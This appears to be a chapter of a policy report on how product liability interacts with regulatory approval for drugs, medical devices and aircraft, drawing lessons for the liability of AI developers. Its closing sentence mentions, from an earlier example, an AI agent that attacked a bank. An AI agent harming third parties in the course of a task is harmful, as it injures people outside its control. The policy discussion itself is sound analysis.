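| Bartlett (generic drug) | No | The patient lost an award of over $21 million |
| Merck (brand-name drug) | Yes, unless the FDA would have rejected the change | Sent back to the lower court |

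Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's antinausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and some of it reached an artery. The FDA-approved label mentioned the danger of gangrene but did not specifically warn about this method of injection, which is riskier than using a drip. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider Wyeth's compliance with FDA requirements, but that complying did not establish that the warnings were adequate. The jury awarded $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for Levine's settlement with the clinic.

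Wyeth argued that it couldn't have changed an approved label. But an FDA regulation allowed a company to add or strengthen a warning based on new information while seeking approval for the change. Levine's lawyers had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, and the trial court found that neither the company nor the FDA had given more than "passing attention" to the choice between direct injection and a drip.

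Wyeth also argued that juries should not second-guess an expert agency. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that Congress had known about drug lawsuits for 70 years and never barred them, although it had enacted a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976. The Court cited the 1933 witnesses as evidence that Congress expected state claims to continue. It noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that companies knew more than the agency about their own drugs, especially after the drugs went on sale.

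Justice Alito, dissenting, objected that a jury sees only the injured patient, while the FDA has to consider everyone who might benefit. He noted that the agency permits direct injection of some far more toxic cancer drugs. This is a good argument for deferring to an agency that has weighed the specific risk. Alito believed the FDA had done so, but the trial court's findings suggest otherwise.

The decision did not guarantee that lawsuits would survive. In 2006 the FDA had declared that its approvals preempted conflicting state law, reversing its earlier position. The court gave this declaration no weight, partly because the agency had not consulted the states or the public. But Justice Breyer emphasized that the court had not decided whether a specific FDA regulation with the force of law could block lawsuits. An agency might therefore be able to block them later, even if the legislature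 that created it had left them in place.

### Why patients taking generics have weaker rights

In 1984 Congress made it much easier to sell generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name drugs. A generic manufacturer no longer had to repeat the clinical trials. It had to show that its drug was equivalent to one the FDA had already approved, and it had to use the same label as that drug.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. They claimed that the label should have carried a stronger warning. In PLIVA, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal law barred their claims, because a generic drug's label must match the brand-name label and the manufacturer could not strengthen it on its own. The manufacturer could have asked the FDA for help, but the majority thought that asking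 would not have satisfied a state-law duty to provide a better warning.

The majority admitted that the distinction "makes little sense" from the point of view of the patients, who could have gone ahead with their suits if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name version. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, noted that generics made up 75% of prescription drugs dispensed in 2009. Patients couldn't always avoid the problem by insisting on the brand-name drug, because a third to a half of generics no longer had a brand-name version on the market.

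Karen Bartlett, who suffered terrible skin injuries and lost most of her sight after taking a generic painkiller, brought a different kind of claim. A jury found the drug's design defective and awarded her damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award in 2013. The manufacturer couldn't change the drug's composition, so it could have made the drug reasonably safe under New Hampshire law only by changing the label, which federal law prohibited. A lower court had suggested that the company could obey both laws by not selling the drug, but the majority said this would make impossibility preemption meaningless.

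The court in Bartlett did not decide whether federal law would also bar "absolute liability", under which a company pays for injuries even if it has broken no duty. New Hampshire's strict liability still treated the company as having broken a duty to make its product reasonably safe. A legislature that wants compensation to survive approval might therefore have more success with a rule that only assigns the cost of injuries than with one that tells companies to behave differently from how the regulator requires. It would be safer to state in the approval statute that compensation survives.

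Congress passed the 1984 law to make cheap drugs available, and there is little sign that it meant to change patients' rights to sue. But the new route to approval removed the generic manufacturer's control over its label, and 27 years later that turned out to remove the patient's claim too. The 1962 savings clause didn't save the claim, because it didn't protect state law that directly conflicted with federal law. Germany's strict liability rule applies to whichever company put the medicine on the market, whether or not that company wrote the label.

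Important new information can emerge about old drugs, as it did with metoclopramide. Generic versions had been available since 1985, but the FDA approved a stronger warning in 2004 and ordered its most prominent type of warning in 2009. The FDA told the court that this happens infrequently, which would make the gap less serious.

The FDA (2013) proposed to fix this by letting generic manufacturers update their warnings before the agency reviewed the change, as brand-name manufacturers could. Supporters said patients would learn about risks sooner. Opponents said generic manufacturers often lacked the data to judge a risk, and versions of the same drug might carry different warnings. They also feared that lawsuits would raise prices or drive companies out of the market. The agency dropped the proposal in its *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule on Supplemental Applications Proposing Labeling Changes*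 (2018), citing these concerns and its limited resources.

### When the agency has refused a warning

Brand-name companies can still win if they show that the FDA would have rejected the warning. In Merck v. Albrecht, more than 500 patients sued over Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug that may make a rare kind of thighbone fracture more likely. Merck had asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to add a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA refused, saying that these might not be clearly related to the fractures reported in medical journals. The agency invited Merck to resubmit, but Merck withdrew the application.

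The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company in this position must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the company it would not approve the warning. A judge, rather than a jury, decides whether the company has done so. This rule gives companies a reason to share bad news with the regulator, because a company that holds back evidence can't use the regulator's refusal as a defence. It also avoids penalizing a company for obeying a decision the agency made knowing the facts.

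Applying the rule has been slow. In 2024 a federal appeals court found the FDA's refusal ambiguous and held that in a close case it had to choose the reading that disfavours preemption (Winston & Strawn, *Supreme Court has a chance to re-clarify Albrecht impossibility preemption test*). The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which supported Merck's appeal, argued that this departed from the 2019 decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, leaving in place a ruling that revived 1,046 cases (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption*, 2025), some of them over fractures that had happened a quarter of a century earlier.

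### Michigan's shield for approved drugs

A state can also decide that approval should protect a company from lawsuits. In 1995 Michigan barred product liability suits over drugs that had FDA approval and complied with it. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410*, supporters argued at the time that liability left companies with less to invest in research, discouraged newer and safer drugs, and raised insurance premiums. A company lost its protection if it had bribed an FDA official or withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the agency to refuse or withdraw approval.

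Michigan's highest court called the shield "an absolute defense". Patients who sued in other states also failed, according to the Michigan Legislature's analysis. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the repeal in December 2023, and The 'Gander Newsroom's *Whitmer signs law making it easier to sue drug companies* (2023) reported that it would take effect the following February. JD Supra's *Michigan repeals pharma immunity* notes that companies kept some protection. Michigan law still presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal standards, but a patient can now rebut it.

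Michigan's liability shield is poor evidence about whether liability makes drugs safer. Companies sell the same drugs with the same labels nationwide, and only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan, so a company that could still be sued in the other states had almost as much reason to be careful as before. For the same reason, Michigan could hardly have expected its law to produce much extra research or many new drugs. Its residents gave up compensation in exchange for benefits that, if they existed, would mostly have gone to people elsewhere.

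### Vaccines and what liability adds after approval

A nationwide change in liability is a better test. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines, particularly the whooping cough vaccine, led some manufacturers to leave the market and others to raise their prices. Regulators had approved these vaccines, and public health officials wanted almost every child to receive them. In 1986 Congress created a compensation program, which began operating in 1988. It is funded by a tax on vaccines and pays for recognized injuries without requiring families to prove fault. Families must apply to the program before they can sue a manufacturer.

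Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2010), in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, use this change to examine what liability adds to approval. They find that the program reduced vaccine prices without affecting safety. They reason that if the FDA already requires more safety than the threat of a lawsuit would produce, liability raises prices without making companies invest more in safety. They also argue that reducing liability may make society worse off where no such agency exists.

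This reasoning holds for a vaccine if the FDA has already required every worthwhile precaution. Suppose, as an invented example, that such a vaccine costs $10 a dose to make and seriously injures one child in a million, and each injury leads to $2 million in damages. That adds $2 to the expected cost of each dose. If the manufacturer also spends $2 a dose on legal costs, it has to charge $14 rather than $10, and the extra $4 buys no additional safety.

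But suppose the manufacturer discovers a purification step that costs $1 a dose and halves the injuries, and the FDA doesn't know about it. With liability, the step saves the manufacturer $2, so the manufacturer has a reason to adopt it. Without liability, the step costs $1 and saves nothing. Whether liability improves safety therefore depends on whether the manufacturer knows about useful precautions that the FDA hasn't required.

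The safety finding also needs some caution. At one injury per million doses, giving one dose to each of four million children would injure about four of them. If weaker incentives raised that to six, researchers would struggle to distinguish the increase from chance. Vaccines that companies designed while they still feared lawsuits also remained in use after 1988, so any loss of safety might have taken years to appear.

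Injured children could still receive compensation under the vaccine program, but Mensing and Demahy got no such substitute for a lawsuit when federal law barred their claims. Vaccines that governments recommend for nearly every child are also likely to attract much closer official attention than Phenergan's label did. Philipson and colleagues give a good reason to replace lawsuits over products that the regulator watches closely, but their reasoning is weaker for risks that appear after approval and that the company notices first.

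## Medical devices: late approval, exempted products and unequal rights to sue

When Congress introduced drug approval in 1938, it did not extend the requirement to medical devices. The Supreme Court explained in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) that the FDA could act against adulterated or misbranded devices but had no control over the introduction of new ones. For nearly four decades, the threat of a lawsuit was the main legal reason for American device makers to be careful.

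### The Dalkon Shield

The best-known failure of this arrangement was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb. The drug company A.H. Robins began selling it in January 1971 and promoted it as safe. The journalist Morton Mintz writes that Robins distributed 4.5 million Shields in eighty countries. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), about 2.2 million women were using it within a few years. Many became pregnant anyway, and others suffered serious infections, some of them fatal. Robins stopped selling the Shield in the United States in 1974, at the FDA's urging.

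When Robins filed for bankruptcy in August 1985, it had just had record sales of $632 million but faced more than 12,000 lawsuits (Time, *Robins Runs for Shelter*). It listed assets of $466 million (Los Angeles Times, *Dalkon Shield Company Files for Bankruptcy*). The reorganization plan called for a compensation trust of nearly $2.5 billion, more than five times those assets, and a $3.2 billion takeover by American Home Products (Los Angeles Times, *Dalkon Shield Claimants OK Reorganization*, 1988). The trust paid almost $3 billion to over 218,000 claimants before it closed in 2000 (University of Virginia Library, *Dalkon Shield Claimants Trust papers*), an average of less than $14,000 each. One woman who said she had needed ten operations was offered $5,500.

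The judgment-proof problem explains only part of what happened, because Robins had enough money for liability to deter it. Time called the Shield a $3 item. At that price, 4.5 million of them would have brought in $13.5 million, and the trust alone paid out more than 200 times as much. If Robins had expected to pay even a hundredth of the eventual bill, it would have had no financial reason to sell the product.

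So Robins either didn't know how dangerous the Shield was or expected to avoid paying. Mintz's account partly supports the second explanation. After the lawsuits began, thousands of company documents disappeared, and officials swore that they didn't remember or hadn't seen reports of the injuries. Delay also weakened the threat of liability, since claimants approved the compensation plan 14 years after the Shield left the American market.

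If approval had been required before sale, a trial with several hundred women would probably have revealed an unusually high pregnancy rate. It would almost certainly have missed the deaths, since even 20 deaths among 2.2 million users is only about one in 110,000.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court noted that many people had concluded that tort law couldn't manage the risks of dangerous devices. California had already passed a law in 1970 requiring devices to be approved before sale, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes governing medical devices.

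### The 1976 amendments

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 divide devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, have to meet only general rules, such as those on labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, may also have to meet performance standards. Class III includes devices that sustain life, such as replacement heart valves, and others that could pose an unreasonable risk of injury.

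A new Class III device normally needs *premarket approval*. The manufacturer must give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the agency weighs its probable benefits against its risks. The FDA once authorized a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those using it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety. It must also report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can withdraw the approval.

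Congress made two exceptions to premarket approval. It couldn't take every existing pacemaker and heart valve off the market while the FDA reviewed them, so it exempted devices already on sale until the agency required approval for them. That exemption alone would have given the makers of old devices a monopoly while their competitors waited for approval. Congress therefore allowed a company to sell a new device without premarket approval if the FDA found it "substantially equivalent" to an exempt one. This is the *510(k) route*, named after a section of the act.

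A device that passes through this route is "cleared". The company needs the FDA's permission to sell it, but clearance is not a full safety approval, because the FDA decides only that the device is as safe and effective as an earlier one. All these comparisons ultimately trace back to devices sold before 1976, and the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) points out that nobody had systematically assessed those devices individually.

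The Institute of Medicine describes the 510(k) route as a "short-term expedient" to help the FDA while it classified every device on the market. But the agency couldn't keep up with full reviews, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device, compared with 20 hours for 510(k) clearance. By 1983, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 Class III devices introduced since 1976 had avoided full review. Reviewing them would have taken 1.2 million hours, equivalent to about 86 people working full time for seven years, and the agency would still have had to review the grandfathered devices.

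Twenty years after the amendments, the FDA had not begun the approval process for pacemakers. It still cleared 228 Class III devices between 2003 and 2007, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices of all classes and gave full approval to 32.

Congress had reason to exempt existing devices, since patients depended on them, but it was wrong not to set a firm date for ending the exemption. Companies preferred the exemption because it was cheaper, and the agency had too few staff to end it.

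### One clause, two different rights to sue

Unlike the drug statutes, the 1976 amendments contained a preemption clause. It prohibited states from imposing any "requirement" concerning a device's safety or effectiveness that differed from or added to a federal requirement. The clause didn't mention lawsuits, so the courts had to decide whether a manufacturer's ordinary duty to take care counted as a state requirement.

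Lora Lohr depended on a pacemaker that failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, which carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic had told the FDA about this lead in October 1982 and received clearance by the end of November. The agency warned in its letter that clearance was not approval and that calling it approval would be misleading.

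Medtronic nevertheless argued that federal law barred Lohr's suit, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1996. The FDA had allowed Medtronic to sell the lead but had not required any particular design, so no federal design requirement conflicted with Florida's tort law. The court reasoned that Congress had created the 510(k) route to preserve the status quo for such devices, including the possibility of lawsuits.

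Charles Riegel was injured by a fully approved device. In 1996 his doctor inserted a Medtronic balloon catheter into a badly calcified artery, although the label advised against this. The doctor inflated the catheter to ten atmospheres, above the label's maximum of eight, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery.

The Supreme Court ruled against Riegel, eight to one. Medtronic had to make the catheter almost exactly as the FDA had approved it, so the approval imposed federal requirements, and New York's tort duties would have added to them. Justice Scalia also made the objection to juries that Justice Alito repeated a year later in Wyeth. Riegel might well have lost before a jury anyway, given how his doctor had used the catheter, but the ruling also applies to patients with much stronger cases.

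| | Cleared device | Fully approved device |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the FDA decides | It is equivalent to an earlier device | It is reasonably safe and effective |
| Average FDA review | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Suit claiming that the design was unsafe | Generally allowed | Generally barred |
| Suit based on a breach of FDA rules | Allowed | Allowed if state law imposes a matching duty |

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had written the clause to control state approval systems like California's. She noted that Congress had given injured patients no federal remedy to replace the lawsuits. Justice Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the text covered more than Congress had envisioned. One broad word in an approval statute can decide who has a right to sue, and its drafters may not learn its effect for decades. This ruling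 came 32 years after Congress passed the clause.

The result makes some sense, because a patient whose device got little federal scrutiny can ask a jury to examine it, and a company that has been through a demanding review gets some protection from lawsuits. But this arrangement works badly for patients when the review misses a defect.

Reviews often miss defects. Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that received full approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had been subject to serious recalls, according to Craven (2026), *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main studies had typically followed patients for only six to nine months. The researchers attributed 72% of the recalls to causes that arose before the device went on sale, and design problems were among the most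 common. Under Riegel, injured patients generally cannot sue over a design problem if the company followed the approved design.

The ruling also appears to have affected companies' behavior. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose after 2008 relative to those in low-risk categories. The rise could mean that protection from lawsuits persuaded companies to choose full review, which would be good for safety, or to develop riskier products, which might not be.

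### Hip implants and pelvic mesh

Cleared devices have also caused widespread harm. Some metal-on-metal hip implants shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold one called the ASR XL in the United States after the FDA cleared it as equivalent to earlier implants. Katie Korgaokar, who received a DePuy hip in 2006, got a recall letter in 2010. The recall affected nearly 93,000 people worldwide, according to the press release *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011).

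The FDA had only cleared the hip, so American patients could sue over its design. In 2013 DePuy agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims. If the FDA had fully approved the design, Riegel would have barred most of those claims.

The history of pelvic mesh is similar. Surgeons used it to support organs that had slipped out of place (prolapse), and the FDA cleared it as equivalent to older surgical mesh. Many women reported severe pain or mesh that had worn through tissue, and tens of thousands sued. In 2016 the FDA moved prolapse mesh implanted through the vagina into Class III and required approval. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for this use because they had not shown that it was reasonably safe and effective.

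The right to sue was valuable to these patients, but it didn't keep the products off the market. As with the Dalkon Shield, companies paid compensation years after the injuries. The FDA asked for proof of safety only after surgeons had used the mesh for many years.

### Comparing recalls

The most widely cited argument that full approval makes devices safer is Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011). They examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 that involved a risk of serious health problems or death. In 80 cases (71%), the device had come through the 510(k) route. In 21 (19%), it had full approval, and in eight it was exempt from review.

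These shares are weak evidence of which route is safer, because the FDA clears far more devices than it approves. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017.

| | Cleared devices | Fully approved devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share of all recalled devices | 97% | 3% |
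| Proportion recalled | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Proportion with a recall in the most serious category | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Cleared devices made up nearly all of the recalled products, but an individual approved device was much more likely to be recalled. After accounting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared devices and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

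The recall rates also don't show that full approval makes devices more dangerous, because they combine the effects of the device's inherent danger, the FDA's review, monitoring after release and the liability rules. The FDA reserves full approval mainly for high-risk devices, such as heart valves. Approved devices also get closer monitoring after release, which may uncover more faults. And the study began just before Riegel, so almost all of its approved devices were also protected from most lawsuits. Separating these effects would require comparing similar devices under different rules, or the same kind of device before and after a change in the law.

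The Institute of Medicine's committee saw no public health crisis from unsafe devices, and it thought the available data were too poor to support confident conclusions about the safety of cleared devices. But it objected to the legal standard, concluding that the 510(k) route could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as a company had to show only equivalence to an earlier device. It recommended gathering better information and then replacing the route for Class II devices.

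The device industry's main lobbying group said the recommendation would replace the current system with "an untried, unproven and unspecified new legal structure", Pharmaceutical Processing World reported. The criticism was partly fair, since the committee admitted that it didn't have enough information to design the replacement. But it lacked that information because companies had been allowed to sell devices for 35 years without being required to produce it. Congress has kept the 510(k) route.

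More recent figures illustrate critics' concern about clearing devices by comparison with earlier ones. The think tank CEPR cites a study of 127 cleared devices that had recalls in the most serious category between 2017 and 2021. The FDA had cleared 44% of them by comparing them with a device that also had such a recall. Estimating how much this increased the risk would require the same figure for devices that were never recalled.

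### Liability and the development of new devices

Defenders of preemption argue that lawsuits discourage useful innovation. In the Riegel opinion, Justice Scalia suggested that Congress had worried about patients who would go without new devices if juries could apply the tort law of 50 states to those devices. The best evidence comes from the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, and it indicates that the effect of lawsuits on innovation depends heavily on who gets sued.

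*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examines 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. During large lawsuits, which typically lasted about seven years, the defendants introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category concerned. Introductions recovered soon after the litigation ended. The defendants did not reduce their patenting, nor did they introduce fewer products in other categories, even closely related ones.

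Products introduced after the lawsuits also had fewer and less severe reported injuries and malfunctions. Some improvement would be likely even if lawsuits had no effect, because companies get sued over their worst products, and the next ones will usually be better. But the companies also appeared to put more resources into safety-related technology, which suggests the litigation did influence them. Philipson and colleagues found no such effect on vaccine safety.

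The study also found that the FDA's disclosure of device problems significantly affected the likelihood of litigation. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency kept reports of problems with about 100 types of device in a database that the public couldn't see, and Galasso and Luo compared these with publicly available reports. An agency can therefore weaken liability by keeping its safety data secret, even without a preemption clause.

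Liability did much more damage to innovation when it fell on companies that supplied materials for implants. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold polymers to implant manufacturers but left them to test the finished products. Vitek, the leading manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after serious problems with its products. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it could afford to pay. A leading manufacturer of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and its suppliers faced many lawsuits.

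Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, so many stopped selling to implant manufacturers. Suppose a supplier makes $100,000 a year from implant materials and expects to spend $1 million a year defending itself in court. It will leave the market even if it wins every case, and a manufacturer that relied on it may then be unable to make even a safe implant.

In a 2019 working paper, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the failure of those products would not drive the results. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American companies' implant patenting also fell relative to foreign companies', which had better access to other suppliers. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the lost devices at $4.1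 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from injuries avoided.

Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because many start-ups depend on a few large suppliers and may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. A developer that licenses a frontier model to start-ups is in some ways like DuPont. But DuPont had little control over the design of a jaw implant, while an AI developer can test its model for dangerous capabilities and change how it behaves. Exempting the AI developer from liability would therefore remove a much more useful incentive.

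Congress responded to the shortage with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The act protected companies that supplied materials or parts for implants, provided they did not also design or produce the implants. Patients could still sue the manufacturers. The protection covered new lawsuits even over injuries that happened before the act. Implant patenting began to recover four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo didn't try to estimate precisely how much of the recovery was due to the act.

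## Aviation: certification and liability limits within a few years of each other

For decades, lawsuits were almost the only restraint on American device makers, but aviation got both liability rules and an approval requirement within seven years. In 1922 a model state law included a special liability rule for aviation, in 1926 Congress introduced certification of aircraft and pilots, and in 1929 the Warsaw Convention capped the damages airlines owed passengers.

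### Strict liability for damage on the ground

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a group of lawyers who draft model statutes that each state can adopt or ignore, wrote the Uniform State Law for Aeronautics. It made an aircraft's owner "absolutely liable" for injury or damage on the ground, even if the owner was not negligent, unless the victim's own negligence contributed. The rule remains in the Delaware Code's *Damage on land; liability* (2023).

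At the time, many lawyers still thought of the airplane as "an inherently dangerous instrumentality", as *Aircraft Law of Illinois*, a law journal's note on state legislation, called it. If a plane fell through a family's roof, the family could have done nothing to prevent it and would have struggled to prove what the pilot did wrong. In return for absolute liability, the model law gave aviators the right to fly over other people's land. The Fourth Circuit noted in *United States v. Praylou et al* (1953) that the South Carolina act that conferred this right also imposed the liability.

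Liability rules were enacted before approval rules, but only in part of the country. At least ten states adopted the strict liability clause, some as late as 1929. Hearne's *The Liability of an Aviator for Damage to Persons and Property* (1931) found that Arizona and Connecticut held owners liable only for the pilot's negligence, while Pennsylvania applied its ordinary tort rules. The commissioners withdrew their model law in 1938. Some states still have strict liability, but others have softened it. Wisconsin now presumes that the owner was negligent and lets the owner prove otherwise, according to *Liability Falls Out of Favor for Aircraft Owners*, by the law firm Amundsen Davis.

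### The industry asks for certification

President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012), which now certifies American aircraft, aviation leaders had urged him to do so because they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* adds that many people feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots.

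The industry had good reason to ask for government certification. Passengers can't tell a sound aircraft from a bad one, so one operator's crash can frighten away other operators' customers. The threat of a lawsuit might make an airline more careful, but a government certificate could also persuade people to fly.

The act gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. It also required the department to "foster air commerce", so the same officials had to promote the industry and regulate it. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had campaigned for federal safety regulation, was the first to run the new aviation branch.

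### A cap for an infant industry

Governments negotiated the Warsaw Convention at conferences in 1925 and 1929. A US court explained in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983* that they wanted to set uniform rules for flights between countries with different legal systems and to limit airlines' liability so that a young industry could attract capital.

The treaty also helped passengers by presuming that the airline was at fault for a death or injury unless it proved that it had taken all necessary precautions. This was valuable when a crash left little evidence and the airline held most of it. But unless the airline had committed wilful misconduct, a passenger's family could recover only about $8,300. For losses above that sum, the treaty made even a rich airline as hard to deter as one that could not pay.

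| Agreement | What an airline owed for a passenger's death |
| --- | --- |
| Warsaw Convention, 1929 | Up to about $8,300, unless the airline disproved fault |
| Carriers' agreement, 1966 | Up to $75,000, regardless of fault |
| Montreal Convention, 1999 | A first tier regardless of fault, then unlimited damages unless the airline disproves negligence |

The United States joined the Warsaw Convention in 1934, but in 1965 it gave notice that it would leave because it considered the cap too low. It stayed after airlines agreed to pay up to $75,000 on flights to, from or through the country. The new limit was much higher but still fixed, and American prices rose about fivefold between 1966 and 1999. In 1999, $75,000 bought less than $15,000 had bought in 1966.

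The original reason for the cap had disappeared long before then. By about 1980 airlines no longer had the trouble raising money that an infant industry might, and flying was one of the safest ways to travel. But changing the treaty required agreement among governments, and more than 120 had joined by the 1980s. Airlines knew they benefited from the cap, while the people who would lose from it didn't yet know they would. Some airlines began to waive the limit voluntarily in the 1990s, but the treaty did not change until the Montreal Convention replaced it for the countries that joined.

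The Montreal figure is a threshold rather than a cap. IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, tells carriers to inform passengers that there is no financial limit for death or injury. Up to the threshold, the airline can't escape liability by showing that it took care. Above it, the law firm Deneys explains, the airline can defend itself by showing that it was not negligent. The threshold was set at about $202,500 from December 2024, according to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency (*International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation*, 2024). The treaty expresses it in Special Drawing Rights, a unit defined by the International Monetary Fund, and it has risen from 100,000 to 151,880.

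The Montreal Convention also accounts for inflation. ICAO periodically reviews the liability limits, and an increase takes effect unless a majority of member countries object. The limits are therefore more likely to keep up with inflation than Warsaw's limit, which lost real value when governments did nothing. A legislature that wanted to cap AI developers' liability to help them raise capital, as governments have done for nuclear operators, could copy this review process or give the cap an expiry date.

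### What a type certificate does

The Warsaw cap protected airlines but not the companies that built their aircraft. Those companies had to obtain a *type certificate*. This certificate approves a design, and each aircraft built to that design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness. A court quoted in Amundsen Davis' *FAA Preemption* explained that the FAA issues a type certificate when it finds that a product is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's "minimum standards".

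A company can't lawfully put an ordinary new airliner into passenger service without this approval, but having it generally doesn't stop an injured person from suing over the design. The leading case is Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2016.

After David Sikkelee died in a plane crash, his wife, Jill, sued the engine's manufacturer, Lycoming, alleging a defective design. The trial court threw out her design claims because it thought federal regulation covered the whole field of aircraft design. The Third Circuit reversed. According to Lane Powell's *Third Circuit Again Reverses District Court's Preemption Ruling*, two of its reasons were that Congress had not meant to displace product liability claims "in a categorical way" and had not created a federal standard of care for people injured by defective aircraft.

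The court had asked the FAA for its opinion and then rejected much of it. According to Mondaq, the agency agreed that a type certificate did not automatically bar a lawsuit. But it thought federal standards of care should govern design suits, and that its approval of a specific feature should block any claim that the feature should have been designed differently. Because a company submits its whole design for approval, the second rule could have barred many suits, depending on how much detail counted as specifically approved.

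Lycoming then argued that it couldn't have changed the engine without the FAA's permission, and the trial court ruled for it again. In 2018 a divided Third Circuit reversed that decision too. According to LexBlog, a suit can go ahead unless the manufacturer shows that the FAA would have refused the change. The rule resembles the Supreme Court's rule for brand-name drugs.

The Third Circuit's decisions bind federal courts in only a few states, and the Supreme Court declined to review the 2016 ruling. But a 1994 federal law also supports the conclusion that type certificates do not bar design suits. If they did, Congress would have had little reason to protect manufacturers from suits over old aircraft.

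### Did lawsuits nearly destroy light-aircraft manufacture?

Congress passed that statute, the General Aviation Revitalization Act, to rescue the makers of small aircraft. Annual sales had fallen from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The industry's liability costs had risen from $24 million in 1978 to more than $200 million by the mid-1980s. Manufacturers had sold tens of thousands of aircraft since the 1940s and faced suits even over planes that had been flying for more than 20 years.

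Lawsuits are a poor explanation for the start of the collapse, because sales had already dropped to about 4,300 by 1982 and much of the growth in litigation came later in the decade. The early 1980s also brought a recession, expensive fuel and very high interest rates, all of which discourage people from borrowing to buy a plane. New planes also had to compete with the old aircraft that generated the lawsuits, which were much cheaper.

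Falling sales also made the liability problem look worse. Suppose that suits over old aircraft cost the industry $200 million a year. That is about $11,000 per new plane if manufacturers sell 18,000 a year, but $100,000 if they sell 2,000, even if the number of lawsuits stays the same. If manufacturers raise prices to cover the difference, they lose more customers. Liability could therefore have deepened a slump that it didn't cause. But a new company with no old aircraft in service wouldn't have these costs, so it could undercut the established ones.

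Nobody seems to have had good figures for the effect on prices. When General Aviation News' *The bottom line* (2005) asked how much liability added to the cost of an airplane, the manufacturers' own association replied that it was looking for those numbers too.

The 1994 act barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people can still sue if the manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA or concealed information from it, if they were on the ground or were patients aboard a medical flight, or if they have a claim under a written warranty. AVweb notes that the act shifted much of the exposure to pilots, owners, mechanics and component makers.

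Kister, in *General Aviation Revitalization Act*, thought the industry was rebounding because of the law. Cessna did resume making piston-engine planes, which it had stopped in 1986. But the industry sold fewer than 3,000 aircraft in 2000, about a sixth of the 1978 figure, even after several years of strong economic growth. If lawsuits had been the main reason for low sales, removing many of them should have raised sales more.

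Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cut-off to study how accidents changed when a manufacturer's liability ended. The manufacturer had sold these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so any change should mostly reflect what owners and pilots did. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident.

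The proposed explanation is that pilots and owners take more care when they can't expect compensation from the manufacturer. Part of the fall came from people flying less and flying differently, so it doesn't mean each hour in the air became 13.6% safer. Still, the fall is good evidence that liability can make people less careful about risks to themselves that they control. This effect doesn't apply to an airline passenger, or to the bank in the earlier example, which had no control over the AI agent that attacked it.

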